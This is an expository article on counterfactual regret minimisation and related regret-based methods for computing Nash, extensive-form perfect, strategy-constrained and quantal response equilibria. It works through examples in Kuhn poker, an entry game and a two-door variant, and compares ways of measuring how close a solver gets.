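# Regret-Based Algorithms for Perfect, Strategy-Constrained and Quantal Response Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games

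## Background: game trees, regret and counterfactual regret minimisation

An extensive-form game is a game represented as a tree of moves. At each branching point, a player or chance selects a move, and each leaf gives every player's payoff. The representation also specifies what players cannot see, so it covers poker, auctions and negotiation as well as games with no hidden information. A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs at every leaf add up to zero. The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

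Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard way to approximate a Nash equilibrium when such a game is very large. A program plays the game against itself repeatedly, keeps a running total at each decision of how much better each action would have done, and shifts its play towards the actions with the highest totals. Variants of CFR were used to find a near-optimal solution of two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015 and in the programs that later beat professionals at the no-limit game. Researchers have also adapted CFR to perfect equilibria, in which play stays sensible after mistakes, to Nash equilibria under limits on the allowed strategies, and to quantal response equilibria, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Most of these adaptations change only one part of CFR, so the parts need separate introductions.

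### Game trees and strategies

Kuhn poker, a toy game from 1950, has a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes 1 and gets one card. Player 1 then checks or bets 1 more. After a bet, player 2 either calls or folds and loses the ante. After a check, player 2 can check or bet 1. If both check, the higher card wins the ante. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. After a call, the higher card wins 2 instead of 1. There are six equally likely deals with five ways to finish each, so the tree has 30 leaves.

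In Kuhn poker, when player 1 holds the Queen, they do not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. These are two separate positions in the tree, but player 1 has to act the same way in both. A group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart is an information set. Each player has six information sets. Player 1 has three for the opening move, one per card, and three more for replying to a bet after checking.

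Farina (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games*, represents such a game from one player's perspective as a tree in which that player's decisions alternate with observations. In Kuhn poker, player 1 sees a card, then checks or bets. After a bet, player 1 has no more decisions. After a check, player 1 sees the opponent's move and, if it is a bet, folds or calls. This representation requires perfect recall, which means that players never forget their own moves or anything they once knew. Formally, all positions in a player's information set must be preceded by the same sequence of that player's own information sets and actions.

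A behavioural strategy gives a probability distribution over actions at each information set. Suppose that player 1, holding the Queen, checks with probability 0.8 and calls a later bet with probability 0.5. The probability of a called bet then contains the product 0.8 × 0.5. In general, expected payoffs contain products of the player's own action probabilities, which makes them awkward to optimise.

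The sequence form avoids this by storing the products. It assigns a weight to each sequence of the player's own actions, here 0.8 for "check", 0.2 for "bet", 0.4 for "check, then call" and 0.4 for "check, then fold". The weights must satisfy only linear constraints. The empty sequence has weight 1, and the weights of the actions at an information set add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8). Player 1 in Kuhn poker has thirteen sequences, including the empty one. Dividing a weight by its parent's weight recovers the behavioural strategy, except when the parent's weight is zero. For example, a player who never checks the Queen has weight 0 on both "check, then call" and "check, then fold", so the sequence form does not record what that player would do with the Queen when facing a bet.

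With x and y as the two players' sequence-form strategies, the whole game becomes one expression:

max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy

The matrix A has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's, and its entries are payoffs to player 1 times the probability of the chance moves involved. When player 1 bets a King and player 2 calls with a Queen, the entry is 2 × 1/6. The distance of a pair (x, y) from equilibrium is its exploitability, the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses:

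exploitability(x, y) = max over x̂ of x̂ᵀAy − min over ŷ of xᵀAŷ

It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Let the players meet for T rounds, with strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t. After each round player 1 learns the vector Ayₜ, the worth of each of player 1's sequences against yₜ, and player 2 learns −Aᵀxₜ. A player's regret (external regret, in full) is the amount by which the best single strategy in hindsight would have beaten the strategies actually played:

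Reg₁(T) = max over x̂ of Σₜ (x̂ − xₜ)ᵀAyₜ

Reg₂(T) = max over ŷ of Σₜ xₜᵀA(yₜ − ŷ)

A regret minimiser is an algorithm whose average regret, Reg(T)/T, goes to zero whatever the opponent does. The benchmark looks modest, since it never changes its strategy during the T rounds, but it is enough. Add the two regrets. The players' actual payoffs, Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ, enter once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancel. What remains is the best response to the sum of all yₜ minus the best response to the sum of all xₜ. Because payoffs are linear in the sequence form, each sum is T times an average strategy, so

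Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T) = T × exploitability(x̄, ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the plain averages of the strategies played. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, state the link in this exact form. Older papers give it as a bound: if both average regrets are below ε, the averages form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε.

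The equality concerns only the average strategies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players can cycle between heads and tails forever while their averages converge to one half each. Researchers therefore distinguish the average iterate, which is the average of all strategies an algorithm has played, from the last iterate, which is the strategy it plays at the end. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) adds the best iterate, which is the least exploitable pair of strategies reached during the run, and separates two meanings of last-iterate convergence. In the weaker sense, the exploitability of the last iterate goes to zero, but the strategies may still drift among several equilibria. In the stronger sense, the strategies converge to a single equilibrium.

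### Regret matching and regret matching+

For a single decision with a handful of actions, regret matching is the simplest regret minimiser in wide use. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced it in 2000. Let uₜ(a) be the payoff that action a would have had in round t, and xₜ(a) the probability that the player gave it. The round's regret for a is

gₜ(a) = uₜ(a) − Σ over b of xₜ(b)uₜ(b)

Regret matching keeps a running total for each action and plays in proportion to the positive totals:

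rₜ₊₁(a) = rₜ(a) + gₜ(a)

xₜ₊₁(a) = max(rₜ₊₁(a), 0) / Σ over b of max(rₜ₊₁(b), 0)

If no total is positive it plays uniformly. Regret matching+, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, uses the same rule for choosing probabilities but never lets a total fall below zero:

qₜ₊₁(a) = max(qₜ(a) + gₜ(a), 0)

If three actions have total regrets of 4, 1 and −3, regret matching plays them with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Suppose the next payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. The current mix earns 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the round's regrets are −1, 4 and 9, the new totals are 3, 5 and 6, and the next probabilities are 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14. Regret matching+ would have held the third total at 0 instead of −3, so its new totals are 3, 5 and 9, and it plays the third action with probability 9/17 instead of 6/14. It therefore returns faster to an action that starts doing well after a long bad record.

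The proof that regret stays small starts from the fact that the new regrets, weighted by the current mix, always sum to zero (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0). Since the mix is proportional to the positive totals, the vector of positive totals is at right angles to the vector of new regrets, gₜ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the positive totals grows in each round by at most the squared length of gₜ, which is at most nΔ² with n actions and payoffs in a range of width Δ. After T rounds, no total exceeds Δ√(nT), so the average regret is at most Δ√n/√T. The same argument covers regret matching+, because its totals are never smaller than the true ones.

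Neither rule has a step size to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the probabilities. This is convenient in a game tree, where payoffs deep in the tree are scaled down much more than payoffs near the root.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching keeps one regret total per option. If the options are complete plans for a game tree, each fixing an action at every information set, there are far too many to track. Even in Kuhn poker, player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 plans. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that it is enough to run a separate small regret minimiser at each information set, provided that each receives the right payoffs.

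The right payoffs to use at each information set are counterfactual values. The counterfactual value of an action is the sum of the payoffs at every leaf the action can lead to, each multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent play towards that leaf and by the probability that the player's own later moves lead there. It is called counterfactual because it leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, as though the player had steered to the information set on purpose.

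In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 holds the Queen and plays every decision 50–50. With the King, player 2 bets after a check and calls after a bet. With the Jack, player 2 bluffs half the time after a check and folds to a bet. The computation starts at the bottom of the tree, where player 1 has checked and faces a bet. Play reaches this point with weight 1/6 when player 2 has the King and 1/12 when player 2 has the Jack. Folding loses 1 either way, for a value of −1/4. Calling loses 2 to the King and wins 2 from the Jack, for a value of −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6. The 50–50 mix is worth −5/24.

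One level up, that −5/24 is part of the value of checking. The rest is the +1/12 from an opponent with the Jack who checks behind and loses the ante, so checking is worth −1/8. Betting loses 2 to the King and wins 1 from the Jack, so it is worth −2/6 + 1/6 = −1/6.

| Player 1 holds the Queen | Action | Counterfactual value | Value of 50–50 play | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | check | −6/48 | −7/48 | +1/48 |
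| Opening move | bet | −8/48 | −7/48 | −1/48 |
| Reply to a bet | call | −8/48 | −10/48 | +2/48 |
| Reply to a bet | fold | −12/48 | −10/48 | −2/48 |

If all totals started at zero, regret matching would next have player 1 always check and call with the Queen. A full iteration of CFR does this computation for both players at all information sets in one sweep from the leaves to the root, adds the regrets to the totals and computes the next strategies from them.

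The output is the average strategy, since, as *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the strategy at any single iteration may not converge. The averaging needs some care. Suppose that in one iteration player 1 always checks the Queen and never calls with it, and in the next checks with probability 0.2 and always calls. The plain average of the calling probabilities is 1/2. In the sequence form, "check" averages 0.6 and "check, then call" averages (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1, so the correct average strategy calls with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The strategy that called was rarely in a position to call, and it gets little say. In behavioural terms, the average at an information set weights each iteration by the player's own probability of playing towards it:

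x̄(I, a) = Σₜ πₜ(I)xₜ(I, a) / Σₜ πₜ(I)

Zinkevich and colleagues bound a player's average regret by Δ × |I| × √n / √T, where |I| is the number of that player's information sets and n is the largest number of actions at any of them. Exploitability therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The constant is pessimistic: for Kuhn poker the bound is about 34/√T per player, which guarantees exploitability below 0.01 only after about 46 million iterations.

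The general bound is useless for the poker model that Zinkevich and colleagues solved, which had 1.65 × 10¹² game states and 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, the bound on each player's average regret was still about a thousand times the whole range of payoffs. The strategy they computed, using sampled card deals and under 14 days on four processors, was exploitable within the model by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with a loss of 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand. They also derived a tighter bound specific to poker.

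CFR+, the variant behind the 2015 hold'em result, changes CFR by using regret matching+, weighting iteration t by t in the average, and updating the players in turn instead of together. Its worst-case convergence rate is still 1/√T, though it is much faster in practice. A later refinement, predictive regret matching+, adds a guess at the next payoffs and is the fastest on most benchmark games, but it too converges no faster than 1/√T on one game with three actions per player. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with a variant that never lets the length of the regret vector shrink. In single-move games, its average strategies converge at rate 1/T, the best possible for plain averages, and it matches or beats the original on benchmarks.

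Weighting by the opponent's moves has a side effect, which a much smaller game, the entry game, illustrates. Player 1 either stays out for a payoff of 0 or enters, and after entry player 2 takes either 1 or 5 from player 1. Suppose both players start at 50–50 and player 1 updates first. Entering is worth −3 and staying out 0, so player 1 stays out from then on. Every counterfactual value at player 2's information set then has weight zero, so player 2's regrets never change and player 2 keeps choosing between 1 and 5 with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, with exploitability exactly zero, although taking 1 is plainly worse for player 2 than taking 5. If both players had updated at the same time, player 2's first update would have used a strategy in which player 1 entered half the time, and that would have been enough for player 2 to settle on 5. In plain CFR, whether player 2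 learns to take 5 therefore depends on incidental details such as the order of updates.

### Which changes to a game CFR can absorb

The table for the Queen already contains the reason why local bookkeeping controls the regret of the whole strategy. If player 1 switched from 50–50 play to checking and calling, the hand's value would rise from −7/48 to −4/48, a gain of 3/48. The local regrets are 1/48 for checking and 2/48 for calling, and the new strategy always plays towards the second decision, so the sum is 1/48 + 1 × 2/48 = 3/48. The match is exact in every game with perfect recall. The gain from any alternative strategy is the sum, over information sets, of its local gains, each times the alternative's own probability of reaching that information set. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) gives this as the standard identity behind CFR. Summing over rounds, and replacing each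 local gain by the largest possible one, bounds the total regret:

Reg(T) ≤ max over x̂ of Σ over I of π(x̂, I) × Reg(I, T)

Here π(x̂, I) is the probability that x̂ plays towards I, and Reg(I, T) is the regret of the small minimiser at I.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, proved that the same bound holds far outside ordinary games. They call the result laminar regret decomposition. At each decision point j, the player may have any closed convex set of allowed distributions instead of all of them. The player's loss may also be curved, as long as it has the form

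ℓ(x) = Σ over j of π(x, j) × ℓⱼ(xⱼ)

with each ℓⱼ convex. In words, each decision point has its own convex loss, which counts in proportion to the player's own probability of arriving there. The minimiser at j then faces the loss ℓⱼ(xⱼ) plus, for each action, the probability of that action times the current value of everything below it. In an ordinary game ℓⱼ is linear and this is just the counterfactual value with its sign reversed.

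The key step in the proof is to find the best fixed strategy for a subtree in hindsight by first finding the best continuation below each action, then the best mix of actions at the top. This order works because the choice at one decision point never restricts the choice at another. Whether CFR can easily handle a change to the game depends on whether the change keeps this step valid and preserves the form of the loss.

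Counterfactual regret minimisation can handle convex constraints that apply separately at each information set. Examples are a minimum probability for every action, or a rule that player 1 must call with the Queen at least a tenth of the time when facing a bet. It can also handle a penalty on a player's strategy if the penalty is a sum of terms, one for each information set, each multiplied by the player's own probability of reaching that set. Dilated entropy has this form, with the negative entropy of the player's action probabilities as the term at each information set. Adding this penalty to the payoffs yields one kind of quantal response equilibrium.

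CFR's local regret minimisers cannot enforce a rule that player 1 may bet on at most 30 per cent of all deals. The rule links the three opening decisions, so how much player 1 may bet with the Queen depends on how much they bet with the Jack and the King, and the minimiser at the Queen has no information about that. A cap on the probability of "check, then call" cannot be enforced locally either, because it links an opening move to a later reply, although it is a simple linear constraint in the sequence form. In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) handled limits within single information sets with CFR, and wrote that limits across several still needed linear programming, which scales much less well.

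The theorem also does not cover an entropy penalty that counts every information set equally, however rarely the player reaches it. Such a penalty lacks the required weighting by π(x, j), and adding it would mean dividing the loss by the probability of the player's own earlier moves, so the loss would no longer be local. The theorem also excludes constraints that change while the algorithm runs, because the bound compares play with one fixed strategy from one fixed collection of sets.

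The link from regret to equilibrium still holds when payoffs include the penalties and best responses must respect the limits. Farina and colleagues proved in the 2018 paper that the gap of the average strategies in the changed game is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium of the changed game, which need not be an equilibrium of the original. The theorem does not specify which local regret minimisers to use. Regret matching as set out above assumes that payoffs are linear and that every probability distribution over actions is allowed. Minimum probabilities therefore require a modified version, and a curved loss requires a different algorithm, such as online gradient descent.

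### Alternating updates

When the players update in turn, player 2 responds in iteration t to the strategy that player 1 has just computed instead of the previous one. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that this converges much faster in practice, and Tammelin's CFR+ did it from the start. But the original correctness proof for CFR+ relied on the link between regret and equilibrium, which assumes simultaneous updates.

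In the 2018 counterexample of Farina and colleagues, player 1 picks x between 0 and 1 to minimise the product xy, and player 2 picks y between 0 and 1 to maximise it. In round t they play xₜ = t mod 2 and yₜ = (t + 1) mod 2. Because the players alternate, player 2's payoff in round t uses player 1's next number, xₜ₊₁.

| Round t | xₜ | yₜ | Player 1's loss xₜyₜ | xₜ₊₁ | Player 2's gain xₜ₊₁yₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
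| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 never loses anything, so no fixed number would have done better. Player 2 gains 1 in every second round, which is exactly what playing 1 throughout would have earned. Both regrets are therefore zero after any even number of rounds. But both averages are then 1/2, and player 1 could gain 1/4 by moving to 0 while player 2 could gain 1/4 by moving to 1, so the exploitability stays at 0.5 however long they play.

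The payoffs no longer cancel when the two regrets are added, because player 1's regret contains the payoff of xₜ against yₜ, while player 2's contains the payoff of xₜ₊₁ against the same yₜ. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, derived a corrected bound, in which the exploitability of the average strategies is at most the sum of the average regrets minus the average improvement that player 1's updates make against the opponent's current strategy. In the counterexample, player 1's updates lower its payoff by 1 in every second round, which accounts for the whole 0.5.

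Burch and colleagues proved that regret matching and regret matching+ never produce a new strategy that does worse than the old one against the payoffs just seen. This property extends through the game tree to CFR and CFR+, so the correction term can only help, and CFR+ recovers its original guarantee of order 1/√T. The term is usually positive, which may partly explain why alternation speeds up convergence.

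The repair depends on the update rule, so a solver with another local minimiser needs its own argument. Farina and colleagues thought the problem mostly theoretical for CFR+, but reported erratic behaviour with other minimisers under alternation. Nguyen and colleagues write that papers commonly use alternating updates in their experiments, while their proofs cover simultaneous updates or only each player's own regret. Alternating predictive regret matching+, which performs best on most benchmarks, still has no general convergence guarantee, even for games with a single simultaneous move.

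Their remedy uses a different measure, alternating regret, which counts player 1's losses from both xₜ and xₜ₊₁ against yₜ and so restores the cancellation up to a bounded remainder. With it they proved that a version of the predictive rule that halves the prediction converges at a rate of 1/T in the average iterate, and that the strategies themselves converge to a single equilibrium. They also give a matrix game on which this halved rule converges under alternating updates but, from the same start, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium under simultaneous ones. The proofs cover only single-move games. For game trees, the evidence is experiments on 15 benchmarks, in which the halved rule needed fewer iterations and less time than the full prediction in most comparisons.

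## Choosing an equilibrium concept and a measure of success

In the entry game, plain CFR can end with player 2 choosing between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 5 with equal probability. This result satisfies the definition of Nash equilibrium, so running CFR for longer does not help. The solver needs a different target and a way to measure its distance from it.

### The Nash equilibria of the entry game

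Let p be the probability that player 1 enters, and q the probability that player 2 takes 5 instead of 1 after entry. Player 1's expected payoff is −p(1 + 4q). Player 1 loses at least 1 by entering, whatever player 2 plans, so p = 0 in equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 0 with every plan, so the Nash equilibria are all the pairs with p = 0 and q from 0 to 1, including "stay out, take 1".

Away from equilibrium, player 1 could gain p(1 + 4q) by staying out, and player 2 could gain 4p(1 − q) by always taking 5. These gains add up to an exploitability of 5p. Because q cancels, exploitability is the same for player 2's best and worst plans.

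If player 1 does enter, player 2 gets 1 from "take 1" but could have had 5. The difference of 4 is player 2's information-set regret, the gain available at an information set given that play has reached it. In this game it equals 4(1 − q), which does not depend on p. "Stay out, take 1" therefore has an exploitability of 0 but an information-set regret of 4. The same problem arises even if player 1 sometimes enters. If player 1 enters once in a thousand games and player 2 takes 1, exploitability is only 0.005, which many solvers would accept as converged, but the information-set regret is still 4.

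*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) uses a near-identical zero-sum game in which player 2 gives up 5, and a game that is not zero-sum in which player 1 avoids a move because player 2 threatens a reply that would be a mistake to carry out. In a zero-sum game, a Nash strategy still secures the value of the game against any opponent. It guarantees nothing more, so a player who follows it may give up everything gained from a large mistake by the opponent.

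### Opponents who slip: extensive-form perfect equilibrium

Reinhard Selten proposed the standard fix in 1975. He assumed that players have trembling hands, so they take every action at every information set with probability at least ε. Play then reaches every part of the tree with positive probability, so a bad plan anywhere lowers a player's expected payoff. An equilibrium of this perturbed game is an ε-EFPE, and an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) is a limit of such equilibria as ε goes to zero.

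With ε = 0.01, player 1 enters the entry game with probability 0.01, the least allowed. Player 2 now gains from having a good plan, so takes 5 as often as allowed, with probability 0.99. As ε shrinks, the strategies approach "stay out, take 5", the only EFPE of the game. Like every EFPE, it is also a Nash equilibrium, so playing it loses nothing against a perfect opponent. But stopping at ε = 0.01 leaves an exploitability of 0.05 in the original game, because player 1 is forced to enter occasionally.

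An EFPE accounts for a player's own future trembles as well as the opponent's. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) adapts a one-player example from earlier work in which the player either stops for a payoff of 1, or continues and then chooses between 1 and 0. A player who never trembles is indifferent between stopping and continuing, but one who may tremble at the second choice should stop, and that is the only EFPE. This caution suits a person who makes mistakes but is odd for a program that executes its plan exactly. The related quasi-perfect equilibrium counts only the opponent's future trembles, while proper equilibrium makes more harmful trembles rarer.

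Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2024), in *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, argue that EFPE is useful in practice because programs that play against people face mistakes all the time and should exploit them. However, EFPE assumes that an opponent's mistakes have no pattern beyond a minimum rate, so someone who knows how the opponent tends to err can do better with another concept.

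### Budgets, risk limits and observed behaviour: strategy-constrained equilibrium

Sometimes the unrestricted equilibrium is not an acceptable answer. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2019) addresses the difficulty of combining several objectives into one payoff. In its example, a patroller tries to catch an evader crossing a grid and should also be back at base when time runs out. An earlier model of this game attached a large penalty to not returning, but the size of such a penalty is guesswork because catching evaders and returning to base have no common scale. Davis and colleagues instead cap the probability of failing to return and optimize the patroller's strategy within that cap.

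Constraints can also encode observations of an opponent's play. In poker, players usually see every action but see the opponent's cards only at a showdown. From recorded hands, Davis and colleagues build confidence intervals for how often each public sequence of actions occurs with each of the observer's own cards, and how often each showdown occurs. They then solve the game with the opponent restricted to strategies whose frequencies fall inside these intervals. As more hands are recorded, the intervals narrow and the solution approaches a best response to the real opponent.

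A strategy-constrained Nash equilibrium is a pair of allowed strategies from which neither player can gain by switching to another allowed strategy. The idea has no single inventor, since constraints were already common in single-agent decision problems and one-shot security games, and a linear program for a game in sequence form can take extra linear constraints directly. Davis and colleagues added a method that scales to large games and works for any convex constraints. Special cases include the limits on single decisions that Farina, Kroer and Sandholm handled in 2017 and Selten's trembles.

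Suppose we know from records that player 1 enters in at least a fifth of all entry games, so p must be at least 0.2. In the constrained equilibrium p is exactly 0.2, player 2 always takes 5, and player 1 loses 1 per game on average. Suppose instead that the limit is on player 2, who can take 5 at most 30 per cent of the time. Player 1 then stays out, and every q from 0 to 0.3 gives an equilibrium. Constraints repair plans for positions that play would otherwise never reach only if they force play to go there.

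### Boundedly rational players: quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 for games with a single move and extended it to game trees in 1998. Each player responds to the other with a rule under which every action has positive probability and better actions have higher probability. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states the general definition, which also requires the probabilities to change continuously with the payoffs. The equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is the quantal response to the other. The usual rule is the logit:

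probability of action a = exp(λu(a)) / Σ over b of exp(λu(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of a, and λ is the precision. Play is uniform at λ = 0 and approaches a best response as λ grows. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the most common model of bounded rationality in people. Experiments support it as a predictor of human play, and deployed security systems use it.

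Quantal players, unlike trembling ones, make larger mistakes less often. Suppose λ = 1 and player 2 chooses between prizes of 1 and 5 after seeing player 1 enter. Player 2 takes 5 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98, and player 1, who expects to lose 4.93 by entering, enters with probability 0.007. If the prizes were 1 and 1.1 instead, player 2 would choose the smaller almost half the time. A trembling player 2 would choose it only with the minimum probability allowed.

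### One saddle-point problem

All of these concepts are variations on one formula. With x and y in sequence form and A the payoff matrix, solve

max over x in X′, min over y in Y′, of xᵀAy − τψ₁(x) + τψ₂(y)

where X′ and Y′ are the allowed strategies, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are convex penalties and τ is their weight.

A Nash equilibrium allows every strategy and sets τ = 0. A perturbed game also sets τ = 0 but requires the weight of each sequence to be at least ε times the weight of its parent, which is a linear constraint. In a strategy-constrained equilibrium, the user chooses convex constraints of the form fₖ(x) ≤ 0. A quantal response equilibrium allows every strategy and sets τ = 1/λ, with negative entropy as the penalty. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses this formulation for the single-move case, where the penalty makes the solution unique.

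For the entry game with λ = 1, the objective is −p(1 + 4q) + H(p) − H(q), where H is the entropy of a two-way choice, and the solution is p = 0.041 and q = 0.54. Player 2 takes 5 with probability 0.54 instead of 0.98 because the objective uses expected payoffs from before play begins, when entry is unlikely and the two plans differ by only 4p. The same holds in larger trees. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) matches an entropy-regularised game in sequence form to a quantal equilibrium over complete plans.

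Raising the precision λ does not fix player 2's plan in this version. With λ = 2, q is 0.505, and as λ grows q approaches one half, because entry becomes rare faster than player 2 becomes precise. The limit is a Nash equilibrium but not an EFPE. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this happens in some games. They therefore combine the two changes by shifting the entropy penalty so that every action keeps a probability of at least ε. The resulting equilibria lead to an EFPE if the penalty fades fast enough relative to the trembles.

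The formula also determines which part of CFR has to change:

- Limits at single information sets, trembles included, change only the local regret minimiser, but reaching an EFPE takes a whole series of perturbed games with shrinking ε.
- Limits that link several information sets go into the payoff as prices. The objective becomes xᵀAy − Σₖ νₖfₖ(x), where each multiplier νₖ ≥ 0 rises while player 1 violates constraint k. Player 1's counterfactual values then include the price, player 2's update stays as it was, and the extra memory is proportional to the number of constraints.
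- Entropy penalties need a local minimiser for curved losses. In return, the equilibrium is unique, which makes it easier for the last iterate to converge.

### Measuring the result

Exploitability remains the right measure for a Nash equilibrium, but papers scale it differently. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, add the two players' possible gains from deviating, and Bernasconi and colleagues call the same sum the Nash gap. Davis and colleagues halve it. Milec and colleagues measure one strategy at a time, as the amount a perfect opponent could win against it beyond the value of the game. At p = 0.01 in the entry game, the sum is 0.05, half of it is 0.025, and the measure for single strategies is 0.05 for player 1 and 0 for player 2.

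When strategies are constrained, the best responses must obey the constraints too. With p at least 0.2 and player 2 taking 5, the equilibrium has an exploitability of 1 in the original game, but the constraint prevents player 1 from making that gain, so the exploitability within the constraints is 0. Suppose a solver instead returns p = 0.1, which violates the constraint by 0.1. The best allowed reply then earns player 1 −1, while player 2 can hold the returned strategy to −0.5. The exploitability is therefore −0.5, which looks better than the 0 of an exact equilibrium only because the strategy violates the constraint. The convergence theorems of Davis and colleagues bound exploitability and constraint violation separately, and anyone comparing solvers should report both.

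For a quantal response equilibrium, the matching measure is the gap of the regularised game, which is the players' total possible gain from deviating when payoffs include the penalties. This gap and ordinary exploitability can rank the same solutions in opposite order. At λ = 1, the solution p = 0.041 and q = 0.54 has a regularised gap of 0 and an exploitability of 0.2, while "Stay out, take 5" has a regularised gap of 0.70 and an exploitability of 0. Many researchers add entropy only to stabilise training and still want a Nash equilibrium. They should measure success in the unregularised game, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends.

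A strategy meant for use against one quantal opponent needs another measure, which Milec and colleagues call gain. Gain is the expected payoff above the value of the game when the opponent responds by the quantal rule. It can reverse the ranking of player 2's plans. Suppose player 1 learns the plan in advance and responds with λ = 1. Against "take 5", player 1 enters with probability 0.007, and player 2 gains 0.03 per game. Against "take 1", player 1 enters with probability 0.27, and player 2 gains 0.27. So "take 1", which gives up 4 against a trembling opponent, is the better plan against an opponent whose mistakes are less likely the more they lose.

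Low exploitability is necessary for an EFPE but not sufficient, so researchers also measure information-set regret. Ren and colleagues compute it by dividing the counterfactual regret at an information set by the probability that the opponent's play leads there. In the entry game, this gives 4p(1 − q)/p = 4(1 − q). They report the largest value over all information sets, as Farina and colleagues did in their 2017 paper. Bernasconi and colleagues report the average instead. They also let the player improve every later decision, whereas Ren and colleagues change only one action at a time.

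The choice between the largest and the average regret matters in big games. Six-sided Liar's Dice, a bluffing game that Ren and colleagues used in their tests, has 24,576 information sets. If one set had a regret of 4 and the others had none, the average would be 0.00016. The largest regret shows whether any position is badly played, and the average shows how common such positions are. Exploitability cannot exceed the largest information-set regret times the number of information sets, so a small enough largest regret also guarantees low exploitability. Low exploitability does not guarantee a small largest regret, as the entry game shows.

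Even a regret of zero at every information set does not prove that a strategy is an EFPE. In the tree from Ganzfried, continuing and then choosing the payoff of 1 leaves nothing to gain at either decision, yet the only EFPE is to stop, because a tremble might follow. Information-set regret measures forgone payoffs, so it does not reflect the risk of trembles once their probability has shrunk to zero. In a perturbed game with a fixed ε, trembles still have positive probability and affect the payoffs, so regret does reflect that risk.

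### Information sets that play never reaches

At p = 0 the formula for information-set regret becomes 0/0. In the entry game the regret is still easy to determine, because player 2's information set contains only one position, where the regret is 4(1 − q) whatever player 1's strategy. Most information sets in poker contain several positions, so the regret depends on the player's beliefs, which are the probabilities of being at each position. Bayes' rule defines these beliefs only when play reaches the information set with positive probability.

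Suppose that player 1 can enter by a north door or a south door, and player 2 sees that someone has entered but not where. Player 2 has two replies:

| Player 2's reply | Taken from a north entrant | Taken from a south entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 3 |

Entering always loses, so player 1 stays out. If player 2 plans Right, the information-set regret for this pair of strategies depends on the probability that the entrant is in the north. The regret is 4 if the entrant is certainly in the north and 0 if the entrant is certainly in the south. If the two are equally likely, player 2 gets 3 on average from Left and 2 from Right, so the regret is 1.

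Solvers without trembles often give some actions a probability of exactly zero, so a comparison needs a convention for beliefs at positions that are never reached. Ren and colleagues insert a tremble of 10⁻¹⁵ when they evaluate the unperturbed algorithms. In the two-door game, this amounts to assuming equal chances, and the plan gets a regret of 1. When one position takes two slips to reach and another takes one, it amounts to near-certainty that only one slip occurred. These beliefs are reasonable, but the strategies do not imply them, and another convention would give the same baseline a different score.

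The definition of EFPE is ambiguous in the same way. Farina and colleagues allow each action its own minimum probability, as long as all the minimums shrink to zero. Slips to the south can then be ten times as common as slips to the north, which makes Right the better reply and "stay out, Right" an EFPE. Bernasconi and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, use the same ε for every action, so only Left can be part of an EFPE under their definition.

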